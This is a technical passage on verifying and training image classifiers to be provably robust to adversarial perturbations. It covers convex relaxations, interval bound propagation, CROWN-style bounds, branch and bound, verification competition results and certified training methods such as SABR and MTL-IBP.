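The smallest margin is hard to find over the reachable set because the set isn't convex, so a straight line between two reachable outputs can pass through outputs that no allowed image produces. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) enclose the reachable set in a larger convex set, over which the smallest margin is much easier to find. If the margin is positive throughout the larger set, it is positive throughout the reachable set too. A negative margin somewhere in the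 larger set is inconclusive, because it may occur only at outputs that no allowed image produces.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Let the "image" be a single number with a clean value of 0 and a budget of 1, so that x lies between −1 and 1. Three hidden ReLU units, A, B and C, receive the inputs x, −x and x. With z for a unit's output, the margin is

$$m = 2z_A + 2z_B - z_C + 0.75.$$

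When x is positive, A and C both output x and B outputs 0, so the margin is x + 0.75. When x is negative, only B is active and the margin is −2x + 0.75. The smallest margin is 0.75, at x = 0, so the network is robust. A large network has too many cases to list, so a verifier has to compute a lower bound on the smallest margin instead.

### Interval bound propagation

The method that needs the least computation to produce such a proof is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper limit for each unit, layer by layer. If the inputs to a linear layer have midpoints c and may move by up to r in either direction, its outputs have midpoints Wc + b and may move by up to |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, IBP applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval. The full calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes.

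In the example, each hidden input lies between −1 and 1, so each hidden output lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on the margin is 2·0 + 2·0 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25, which is negative and so doesn't prove that the answer stays the same. The margin can't actually reach −0.25, because C outputs 1 only at x = 1, while A outputs 0 only when x ≤ 0. IBP includes this impossible case because it treats the two outputs as independent, even though both depend on the same x.

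In deeper networks this loss builds up from layer to layer. Wong and Kolter tested a random network with four hidden layers of 100 units, in which one output could vary only between 1.81 and 1.85. Limits computed layer by layer in this way gave a range of −11.68 to 13.47, roughly 600 times too wide. Their own convex set closely matched the true range.

### Relaxing a ReLU

Wong and Kolter construct their set using bounds on each unit's input. For a unit with input ẑ and output z, suppose the verifier already has a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u on ẑ. If ℓ and u have the same sign, the unit is linear between them and needs no approximation.

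If ℓ is negative and u positive, the graph of the unit is a bent line from (ℓ, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains this line is the triangle with those three corners. Its two lower sides are z ≥ 0 and z ≥ ẑ. Its upper side is the line through (ℓ, 0) and (u, u), which has slope u/(u − ℓ), so

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u\,(\hat z - \ell)}{u - \ell}.$$

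For the units in the example, ℓ = −1 and u = 1, so the upper side of the triangle gives the bound z ≤ (ẑ + 1)/2. At ẑ = 0 the real unit outputs 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 0.5.

The error is largest at ẑ = 0, where it equals −uℓ/(u − ℓ), and it vanishes as either limit approaches zero. The looseness of the relaxation therefore depends on how many units have ranges that cross zero and how wide those ranges are. In Wong and Kolter's random networks, the convex set almost coincided with the reachable set at a small budget but became much too large as the budget grew.

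### The linear program

Once triangles have replaced the ReLUs, every remaining condition is a linear equation or inequality, and finding the smallest margin is a linear program:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & c^\top \hat z_k \\
\text{subject to}\quad & x-\epsilon \le z_1 \le x+\epsilon, \\
& \hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i, \\
& \text{the triangle inequalities for every hidden unit.}
\end{aligned}$$

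Here z₁ is the perturbed image, ẑ_k is the list of class scores, and c has a 1 for the true class, a −1 for the wrong class and zeros elsewhere. Units whose range doesn't cross zero keep their exact linear form.

In the example, the margin is smallest when z_A and z_B are as low as the triangles allow and z_C is as high as they allow:

$$2\max(0,x) + 2\max(0,-x) - \tfrac{1}{2}(x+1) + 0.75 \;=\; 2|x| - \tfrac{1}{2}x + 0.25.$$

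The minimum is 0.25, at x = 0, which is positive, so the linear program proves that the network is robust. This bound is 0.5 below the true 0.75 because the triangle overstates C's output by that amount at x = 0. The linear program gives a tighter bound than IBP because all three units share the single variable x.

Linear programs are relatively easy to solve, but this one has a variable for every unit in the network, and the verifier has to solve it for every wrong class of every image. Wong and Kolter judged this impractical with a standard solver.

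### A bound from one backward pass

Duality removes the need to run a solver. Every linear program that minimises one quantity has a dual, a second program that maximises another, and the value of any feasible point of the dual is at most the minimum of the original. Any feasible point therefore gives a valid lower bound on the margin, so a good guess at the dual solution is enough for a proof.

Wong and Kolter showed that a feasible point comes from running a slightly modified network backwards:

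1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Where a unit has a negative weight, replace its output with the upper side of its triangle. Where it has a positive weight, replace its output with the line αẑ, for some slope α between 0 and 1. This line never lies above the ReLU, so the replacement can only lower the margin.
3. The expression is now linear in that layer's inputs, and therefore in the outputs of the layer before it. Repeat step 2 for that layer, and continue back to the image.
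4. The result is a linear function of the image. Its minimum over the ℓ∞ ball is its value at the clean image minus ε times the sum of its absolute weights, exactly as for the linear model at the start of the report.

These are the matrix multiplications of an ordinary backward pass, with a slope between 0 and 1 at each unit whose range crosses zero. In Wong and Kolter's notation the resulting bound is

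$$J = -\sum_i \nu_{i+1}^\top b_i \;-\; x^\top \hat\nu_1 \;-\; \epsilon\,\|\hat\nu_1\|_1 \;+\; \sum_i \sum_{j \in \mathcal{I}_i} \ell_{i,j}\,[\nu_{i,j}]_+ .$$

The vectors ν and ν̂ are the weights that the backward pass carries, with their signs reversed, and ν̂₁ is the one that arrives at the image. The first two terms come from the network's offsets and the clean image. The third is what the attacker can gain from the budget. The last comes from the relaxation and sums over the set ℐ of units whose range crosses zero. Here [ν]₊ is ν where ν is positive and zero elsewhere. Since ℓ is negative for those units, this term can only lower the bound.

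The slopes α are free, and Wong and Kolter simply set each one to u/(u − ℓ), the slope of the triangle's upper side. In the example that is 0.5 for both A and B, and the margin's lower bound becomes

$$2\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}x \;-\; 2\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}x \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}(x+1) + 0.75 \;=\; -\tfrac{1}{2}x + 0.25.$$

The minimum is −0.25, at x = 1. The four terms in the formula for J are 0.75, 0, −0.5 and −0.5, which also sum to −0.25. Fixing the slopes loses the proof that the linear program provided.

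### Choosing better slopes

With general slopes, the bound in the example is

$$0.25 - \big|\,2\alpha_A - 2\alpha_B - 0.5\,\big|.$$

Setting α_A = 0.5 and α_B = 0.25 makes the second term zero and gives 0.25, the same value as the linear program. Once the ranges are fixed, the best choice of slopes always gives the linear program's value, because the backward pass with free slopes is that program's exact dual.

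Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that several verifiers that look quite different differ mainly in their slopes. Fast-Lin uses the same fixed slopes as Wong and Kolter. CROWN picks the lower slope separately for each unit, based on its range, and usually gets tighter bounds. This wouldn't help in the example, because A and B have the same range. Any rule based only on ranges gives them the same slope, and the bound is then −0.25 whatever that slope is.

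A later version, α-CROWN, optimizes the slopes by gradient ascent. Since every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, it can stop as soon as the bound turns positive.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Proves robustness? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 0.75 | Yes |
| Linear program | 0.25 | Yes |
| Backward pass, optimised slopes | 0.25 | Yes |
| Backward pass, fixed slopes | −0.25 | No |
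| IBP | −0.25 | No |

The tie in the last two rows is a coincidence, and IBP can even give a tighter bound. If the margin were just z_A, IBP would give the exact minimum of 0, while a fixed slope of 0.5 would give −0.5.

### Finding the range of every unit

The calculation so far requires ℓ and u for every unit. The verifier can compute them exactly for the first hidden layer, because each unit's input there is a linear function of the image. For a unit in a later layer, Wong and Kolter treat its input as if it were the network's output and bound it from below and above with the same backward pass. This requires the ranges of all earlier layers, so the verifier works through the network one layer at a time. A range that is too wide gives a larger triangle, which widens the ranges in every later layer.

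Wong and Kolter's method needs the equivalent of one pass through the network for each input value, and another, starting partway through, for each unit whose range crosses zero. The input values alone account for 3,072 passes on a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 on a standard-size ImageNet image. Wong and Kolter called the direct calculation completely infeasible for ImageNet, but pointed out that the amount of computation doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the network, as it can for exact methods.

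Wong and Kolter also used the bound to find, for each test image, a distance within which no perturbation can change the label. They searched for the largest ε at which the bound stays positive, which took five or six steps per image. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network, this guaranteed distance was around 0.007 on correctly classified digits, far below the usual budget of 0.3.

### The limit of relaxing one unit at a time

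By 2019 there were many verifiers of this kind, some working with the linear program and others with a dual, each a little tighter than the last. Salman and colleagues showed that the approach has a limit, which they named the convex relaxation barrier. The triangle is the tightest convex set for a ReLU considered as a function of its own input, so no method that relaxes each unit separately can give a tighter bound than the linear program with triangles. They also proved that the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem has the same optimal value, so methods based on that dual face the same limit.

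To see whether the barrier mattered in practice, they solved the linear programs exactly, including one for each limit of every hidden unit, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The table shows results for a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, converted from error rates to the share of test images. The exact solver could run for up to an hour on each image.

| Training | ε | Survive PGD | Proved by exact solver | Proved by linear program | Proved with fixed slopes |
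|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 89.9% | 86.5% | 73.6% | 64.9% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.6% | 51.3% | 34.3% | 24.2% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 95.8% | 94.2% | 90.0% | 86.6% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 84.1% | 65.6% | 38.4% | 28.7% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 86.6% | 85.6% | 82.8% | 81.7% |

For the PGD-trained network at ε = 0.1, solving the linear program exactly proved about 10 percentage points more images safe than the fixed slopes did. The exact solver added another 27 points, and would probably have added more with more time. No method that relaxes units one at a time can prove these additional images safe. The last row is the exception because a network trained to make the bound small leaves little gap for a better relaxation to close.

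Salman and colleagues also estimated the smallest perturbation that changes the label, using ten images from each dataset. On MNIST, for ordinary and PGD-trained networks, the largest perturbation size that the relaxations could prove safe was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest size at which PGD changed the label. On CIFAR-10 the factor was between 1.5 and 2. The true minimum lies between the two sizes, so not all of this gap is due to the relaxations.

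### Tighter relaxations

The triangle relaxation loses the relationships between units. In the worked example, A and C receive the same input, so z_C = z_A. Adding this equation to the linear program turns the margin into z_A + 2z_B + 0.75. Since the units' outputs can't be negative, the lower bound rises to 0.75, which is the exact minimum. Real networks rarely contain two identical units, but inequalities that link several units in a layer can tighten the bound in a similar way.

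The semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) adds such links systematically. It starts from an exact description of a ReLU: z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and z(z − ẑ) = 0. The last condition contains products of variables, which a linear program can't handle, so the relaxation gives each product of two variables its own entry in a matrix. It then requires the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, which is true of any matrix of actual products. The entries link pairs of units, so the barrier doesn't apply.

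The number of entries in the semidefinite relaxation's matrix is the square of the number of variables, so a network with 10,000 units needs about 100 million entries. Salman and colleagues could not see how to extend the method to other operations such as max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values. An earlier semidefinite method by the three researchers who developed this one worked only for fully connected networks with two layers. The semidefinite relaxation also does not always improve on the linear program. On the worked network it gives the same 0.25, because its constraints let C behave like an average of the cases x = 1 and x = −1 while A and B output 0.

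*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier while still treating one unit at a time. The triangle uses only the range of the unit's total input ẑ, but the paper's relaxation also uses the ranges of the separate values that add up to ẑ. For example, suppose a unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂), with x₁ and x₂ each between −1 and 1, so the total lies between −2 and 2. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the total is 0, and the triangle allows an output of up to 1. The paper's relaxation can also require the output to be at most x₂ + 1, which is always true because x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ + 1 is never negative. Here that limits the output to 0, the correct value. With inequalities of this type, the paper's fast algorithm proved more than the best possible method based on triangles.

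### Branch and bound

A relaxation always leaves some safe images unproved. A complete verifier, which eventually settles every case, usually gets there by dividing the problem:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, stop, because the image is safe. If an attack has found an adversarial example, stop as well.
2. Otherwise choose a unit whose range crosses zero and split the problem in two. In one half the unit's input is at least zero, and in the other it is at most zero. The unit is linear in both.
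3. Bound each half separately. Discard any half with a positive bound and split the others again.

In the worked example, splitting on C restricts x to [0, 1] in one half and to [−1, 0] in the other. No unit's input changes sign within either half, so the backward pass is exact and gives 0.75 for both. A verifier can also split the input directly and use only IBP. The pieces [−1, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] have IBP bounds of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.75, which again proves the network robust.

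The procedure must end, because the margin can be computed exactly once every unit in the network is linear. It may take far too long, since each split can double the number of cases and thirty undecided units can produce over a billion. It is practical because a good bound lets the verifier discard most cases early.

The best-known program of this type is α,β-CROWN, where α refers to the optimised slopes and β to the coefficients that account for the splits. In the half where a unit's input ẑ is at least zero, subtracting βẑ from the margin, for any β ≥ 0, never raises it. The minimum of the reduced margin over the whole ball is therefore a valid lower bound for that half, and gradient ascent can tune β along with the slopes. This accounts for the split without a linear-programming solver, and the calculation runs on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN also adds inequalities that cut away parts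 of the relaxed set, and for small networks it can use an exact integer-programming solver.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen tools on 3,373 problems in the main track, each with a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 problems (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second. It settled 3,108 problems without an incorrect answer and finished ahead of tools that other groups had been developing for years.

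The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the networks.

| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, Tiny-ImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
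| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In 2017, some verification problems on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden units each, took days, and others never finished. α,β-CROWN now solves all of them within the time limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The VGG16 result is less impressive than it looks because some of its 18 problems let the attacker change only a single pixel, which leaves almost every unit's range on one side of zero. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet rows are more informative because the attacker may change the whole image. The organisers had removed the images that plain CROWN could prove safe, so the success rates there understate what the verifier would achieve on an unfiltered test set. However, these networks were trained with CROWN's bounds, which makes them easier to verify than other networks of the same size. The transformers were trained mainly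 with PGD. They are about fifty times smaller than the residual networks and the budget is only 1/255, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their problems unsettled. The easy cases had been removed from this set too.

So the kind of network matters as much as its size. When perturbations can affect the whole image, verifiers can handle networks with roughly a few million parameters, provided the networks were trained with verification in mind. The most robust CIFAR-10 network from adversarial training has 366 million parameters, about a hundred times as many.

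Even networks built for verification can be slow to check. For one set of problems in the competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 5% of the images overall and on 14.3% for the worst network. Those timeouts alone add up to nearly five weeks of computing on one machine. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, conclude that hard cases often can't be solved with any reasonable amount of computation.

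### What a certificate asserts

A certificate for an image x with label y states that no image within ε of x, in the chosen norm, receives a label other than y from this network. It holds against every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. It says nothing about a slightly larger budget, about a rotated image or about any other photograph. (Randomised smoothing gives a different kind of certificate, which holds only with high probability, and other methods bound how fast the output can change. According to De Palma, both work best for perturbations of limited Euclidean length.)

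Once a network is in use, nobody knows the true label of an incoming image, but Wong and Kolter's method still works with the predicted label in its place. A certificate then shows that every image within ε of the incoming one gets the same label. The prediction may still be wrong, but an attacker who changed the image by at most ε didn't cause the error, because the original image would have got the same label. Flagging every image without a certificate therefore catches all adversarial examples within this limit, along with some harmless images.

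The guarantee is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. Most verifiers model networks using exact real numbers, but networks run in rounded arithmetic, where even the order of additions can change a result slightly. Ladner and colleagues found no implementation-independent way to define a valid counterexample very close to the boundary. Rounding won't invalidate a proven margin of 0.25, but it might invalidate one of a millionth.

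Verifiers can have bugs as well, and a false proof is hard to detect. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 cases, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. Either ACT is exceptionally good at transformers or some of its proofs are wrong. We can't tell which from the results, because the benchmark's designers had already removed the images on which PGD found an adversarial example. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

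### When no certificate comes back

An image without a certificate may or may not be safe. The network in the worked example is robust by a wide margin, yet two of the methods fail to prove it. A proof can fail because of a real adversarial example, a loose relaxation or a time limit. Only finding an adversarial example shows which of these is the cause, so verifiers usually run an attack such as PGD alongside the proof.

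Verification usually fails on networks that weren't trained with it in mind. Wong and Kolter's bound certified none of the test images for an ordinary MNIST network at ε = 0.1, although the network withstood PGD on 18% of them. De Palma reports that, despite years of progress, verifiers also can't certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time, even though those networks withstand strong attacks. Certifying more than a few images therefore requires planning for verification during training.

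## Training a network so that it can be certified

Wong and Kolter's bound allows an error rate of 100% at ε = 0.1 for an ordinarily trained MNIST network. Training against PGD does little to tighten the bound, because a network can become more robust without becoming easier to verify.

The reverse is also possible, as the small network from the previous section shows. Its margin is 2z_A + 2z_B − z_C + 0.75, with a true minimum of 0.75 and an IBP bound of −0.25. Reducing C's weight from 1 to 0.7 leaves the true minimum at 0.75, so the network is as robust as before, but the IBP bound rises to 0.05 and the proof succeeds. Adversarial training would not push the weight down, because C outputs 0 at the worst point and the loss there doesn't depend on C's weight. A gradient step on the loss computed from the bound would reduce it.

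### The robust loss

Cross-entropy depends only on the margins between the true class and each wrong class. Wong and Kolter replace every margin with its proven lower bound m̲_i, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\;\le\;\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_i}\Big).$$

Suppose an image has margins of 4 and 3 against two wrong classes, and the verifier can only prove that they stay above 1 and −0.5. The ordinary loss is 0.07 and the robust loss is 1.10. Training on the robust loss then mostly raises the bound for the second class, where the proof fails. Every step in computing the bounds, including finding the ranges of the hidden units, has a gradient, so a standard optimiser can minimise the robust loss.

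Wong and Kolter trained a small convolutional network on MNIST this way at ε = 0.1. It misclassified 1.80% of clean digits and 4.11% of those perturbed by PGD. They used the bound to prove that no attack within the budget could raise the error above 5.82%, so the worst-case error is between 4.11% and 5.82%. The only comparable guarantee at the time, from a semidefinite method for two-layer networks, was an error of at most 35%.

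On harder data, the proofs stayed fairly tight but the network lost much more accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, which has small pictures of clothing instead of digits, the proven error was 34.53% and the error under PGD was 31.63%. Clean error was 21.73%, compared with 9.36% under ordinary training.

Training on MNIST took about five hours on one graphics processor and used between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Most of that computation went into bounding the hidden units.

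### Training on interval bounds

Gowal and colleagues made certified training much cheaper in 2018 by using IBP bounds. As Kaulen and colleagues describe it, the loss is

$$\kappa\, L_{\text{clean}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{ver}},$$

where L_ver is the robust loss computed from IBP bounds. Training begins with κ = 1 and ε = 0. Over what were originally hundreds of epochs, κ falls to 0 and ε rises to its final value.

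The gradual increase keeps training stable. IBP bounds on an untrained network are so wide at the full budget that they carry almost no information about the image. With a tiny ε, the bounds are close to the network's actual outputs, and the network can adapt as they widen. Recent schedules raise ε exponentially for the first quarter of this phase and linearly afterwards, so it stays small for longer.

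CROWN-IBP, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2020, uses IBP to bound the hidden units and a single backward pass with CROWN's slopes to bound the final margins. This gives tighter bounds than IBP and avoids a separate backward pass for every hidden unit. A weight β shifts the loss from CROWN-IBP bounds to pure IBP bounds as ε grows, so the tighter bounds mainly help in the early epochs.

Shi and colleagues (2021) shortened the schedule by changing the starting weights. Ordinary initialisation gives a layer with n inputs weights of size around 1/√n, which works because positive and negative terms largely cancel in a forward pass. Interval widths grow with the sum of the absolute weights, which don't cancel and add up to about √n. A layer with 100 inputs can therefore make the intervals roughly ten times as wide, before the ReLUs remove some of that width. They started with much smaller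 weights so that the widths grow at a constant rate from layer to layer. They also used batch normalisation and, while increasing ε, penalised exploding bounds and an imbalance between units that are always on and units that are always off. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, their IBP networks reached 48.9% clean and 35.0% certified accuracy.

### Why looser bounds train better

IBP is the loosest of the common relaxations, yet Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that training on tighter ones gave worse networks. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, they compared five relaxations, measuring the tightness of each on one ordinary MNIST network as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε. They also measured certified accuracy when the same relaxation was used for both training and verification.

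| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP bounds throughout | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's fixed slopes | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Out of memory |

The hBox relaxation treats a unit as IBP does if its range crosses zero and keeps its exact linear form otherwise. It is provably tighter than IBP, so hBox can certify any network that IBP can. The best network for hBox must therefore score at least as well as the best one for IBP. Since training with hBox gave worse networks, gradient descent must be failing to find the good ones.

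Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of how the bounds change with the weights. One is discontinuity. A simple example is a network with output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a trainable parameter. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is always 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU's output z from below with a line that depends on the range of its input ẑ = x + w. If w is zero or less, it uses z ≥ 0 and the bound is 1. If w is slightly positive, it uses z ≥ ẑ and the bound drops to w, which is almost 0. The gradient just below zero does not reflect this drop. In a large network, such a jump occurs wherever a unit's input range becomes symmetric around zero.

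The other property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. IBP bounds are piecewise linear in the first layer's weights. Wong and Kolter's bounds use the slope u/(u − ℓ), and further layers multiply and add such ratios. For two hidden layers of 100 units each, Jovanović and colleagues' formula gives a worst case in which the bound is a ratio of polynomials of degree 60,000, compared with 1 for IBP. Functions of this kind can have many local optima in which training gets stuck.

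IBP is the only one of the five relaxations with neither problem, which fits the table, but five is a small sample. A controlled test by Jovanović and colleagues is more convincing. They artificially loosened IBP by up to a fixed amount and varied only how often the bound jumped. At one setting, certified accuracy on MNIST fell from 78.3% with the fewest jumps to 68.0% with a hundred times as many and 11.3% with a thousand times as many, which is about what a network would score by labelling every digit as a 1.

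They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but removing one fault usually introduced another, and no repaired version beat IBP. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) keeps the relaxation unchanged and smooths the training loss by averaging it over random changes to the weights. In the example with one parameter, the average falls gradually from 1 towards 0 as w passes zero, so the gradient indicates the drop before w reaches zero. Most later methods, however, kept IBP and were designed to make its bound less pessimistic during training.

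### Mixing an attack with a bound

Training on pure IBP bounds suppresses any weight that widens the intervals, including weights the network needs for accuracy. SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces this pressure by bounding the loss over only a small part of the ℓ∞ ball:

1. Run PGD to find a damaging point in the ball.
2. Place a box of half-width τε around that point, where τ is between 0 and 1. If the box would stick out of the ball, move it back inside.
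3. Compute IBP bounds over the small box and train on the resulting loss.

With ε = 8 and τ = 0.1, if the attack moves a pixel value from 100 to 108, the small box covers 106.4 to 108. The intervals start at a tenth of their usual width, and those inside the network are much narrower too.

MTL-IBP, introduced by De Palma and co-workers in 2024, computes the IBP loss over the whole ball but mixes it with the loss at the attack point:

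$$\alpha\, L_{\text{ver}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{adv}}.$$

Both methods span the range from adversarial to certified training. Raising τ from 0 to 1 expands the small box from a single attacked image to the whole ball, and raising α from 0 to 1 shifts the training loss from using only the attack to using only the bound. The small network again illustrates the intermediate settings. Its worst point is x = 0, where the margin is 0.75, and the IBP bound over a box of half-width τ around that point is 0.75 − τ. The table gives the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)).

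| Value of τ or α | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (adversarial training) | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| 0.1 | 0.420 | 0.431 |
| 0.5 | 0.576 | 0.606 |
| 1 (IBP training) | 0.826 | 0.826 |

De Palma calls a loss expressive if it rises continuously from the attack's lower bound to the relaxation's upper bound as one parameter goes from 0 to 1. CC-IBP, one such loss, mixes the margins from the attack and the relaxation instead of their losses.

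For values between 0 and 1, the training loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid, because a verifier computes them after training from sound bounds on the finished network. But the IBP bounds on that network are no longer tight, so verifying it usually requires a branch-and-bound program such as α,β-CROWN.

### Choosing α

The best α depends strongly on the budget. On CIFAR-10, De Palma's settings for MTL-IBP are 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, and those for SABR are 0.01 and 0.7. On Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, all the methods use values of 0.005 or less. A weight of 0.004 can still matter because the IBP loss of a network trained mainly on attacks is very large. At larger budgets, more units have ranges that cross zero and branch and bound can remove less of the looseness afterwards, which is probably why the bound needs more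 weight.

Lowering α raises clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 on Tiny-ImageNet and found that certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply. For two of the larger datasets, De Palma reduced α until certified accuracy began to fall and kept the smallest value before that point. Only a developer who cares more about clean accuracy than certified accuracy has a reason to go slightly lower.

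Other settings interact with α. In Kaulen and colleagues' best MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, the training attack used a budget about twice the test budget, and the IBP bounds used one 8% to 17% larger than the test budget. Searching over α alone is still a sensible start, because doing so in a well-tuned published recipe gave results close to those of their full search, though the full search did somewhat better at 2/255.

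Such a search needs a measure of certified accuracy, and a verifier that takes little compute can give a misleading one. Kaulen and colleagues ranked their selected networks by the accuracy CROWN could certify and by the accuracy branch and bound could certify. For MTL-IBP, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.98 at 8/255 but only 0.33 at 2/255, although the 2/255 figure comes from only ten networks.

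### How much the newer methods gained

For a long time, published comparisons of these methods did not separate differences in algorithms from differences in tuning. Mao and colleagues (2025) reimplemented the main methods consistently in CTBench, a library and benchmark, and tuned each with a grid search. Most of the methods then certified more images than their original papers had reported. Kaulen and colleagues object that CTBench still used a single setting for each method, often one that gave up clean accuracy for a little more certified accuracy. One method can look better than another merely because its designers chose a different balance between the two.

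They therefore compared whole trade-off curves. For each method and budget, an automated search tried 300 combinations of settings and kept those that no other combination beat on both clean and certified accuracy. All networks used CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network that is the field's standard architecture. The table shows clean and then certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. For each method, it uses the retuned network with the higher certified accuracy from those Kaulen and colleagues list.

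| Method and budget | Earlier paper | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2/255 | 66.8% / 52.9% | 67.5% / 56.0% | 69.2% / 56.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, 2/255 | 71.5% / 54.0% | 67.6% / 57.1% | 76.3% / 60.9% |
| SABR, 2/255 | 79.2% / 62.8% | 77.9% / 63.6% | 80.2% / 64.4% |
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 80.1% / 63.2% | 78.8% / 64.4% | 79.9% / 64.5% |
| IBP, 8/255 | 48.9% / 35.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 51.0% / 35.4% |
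| CROWN-IBP, 8/255 | 46.3% / 33.4% | 48.3% / 32.6% | 52.5% / 34.4% |
| SABR, 8/255 | 52.4% / 35.1% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 54.9% / 35.0% |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 53.4% / 35.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 54.2% / 35.3% |

The older methods had been undertuned. With better tuning, CROWN-IBP gained 8.7 points of clean accuracy and 3.8 points of certified accuracy over its CTBench result at 2/255. Much of the improvement for IBP and CROWN-IBP came from keeping some weight κ on the clean loss, which later papers had dropped as unnecessary. The newer methods are still clearly better at 2/255. SABR tends to do better where clean accuracy matters more, and MTL-IBP has a small lead in certified accuracy.

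At 8/255, IBP had reached 35.0% certified accuracy by 2021, and five years of new loss functions have added less than one point. Clean accuracy has improved by a few points, but careful tuning gives plain IBP some of that gain too. Kaulen and colleagues found IBP and CROWN-IBP among the best choices at this budget for a developer who wants higher clean accuracy.

The limit seems to come from this kind of network and training, since a different design does better. In SortNet (Zhang and colleagues, 2022), changing every input value by at most ε changes each output by at most ε, so a margin above 2ε is enough to certify a prediction. SortNet reached 54.8% clean and 40.4% certified accuracy at 8/255. At 2/255, however, its certified accuracy was only 56.9%, well below that of SABR and MTL-IBP.

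### Tuning on the test set

Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the same test images they report results for. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their figures comparable, then repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning. At 2/255, every trade-off curve was worse than the one from tuning on the test set, and at 8/255 almost every one was. They conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well these methods work on new images. Holding out images may also have left fewer for training, which could explain part of the drop.

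Results also depend on the random seed. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained their selected networks with different seeds, the standard deviation reached half a point. The four methods' certified accuracies at 8/255 differ by only about one point, so their order there means little.

### Distillation from a robust teacher

Certified networks are less accurate on clean images than adversarially trained networks, which De Palma uses as teachers. The teacher trains against ten-step PGD and has the same architecture as the certified network, called the student. The student trains on the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty on the distance between its features (the outputs of the last hidden layer) and the teacher's. The penalty compares the teacher's features on the clean image with a mixture of the student's features under attack and their IBP bounds, using the same α as the CC-IBP loss.

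The figures below are averages over six runs.

| Dataset and budget | CC-IBP, clean / certified | With teacher, clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8% / 63.5% | 81.6% / 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1% / 34.9% | 55.2% / 35.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3% / 26.5% | 43.9% / 27.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.4% / 13.6% | 28.6% / 14.1% |

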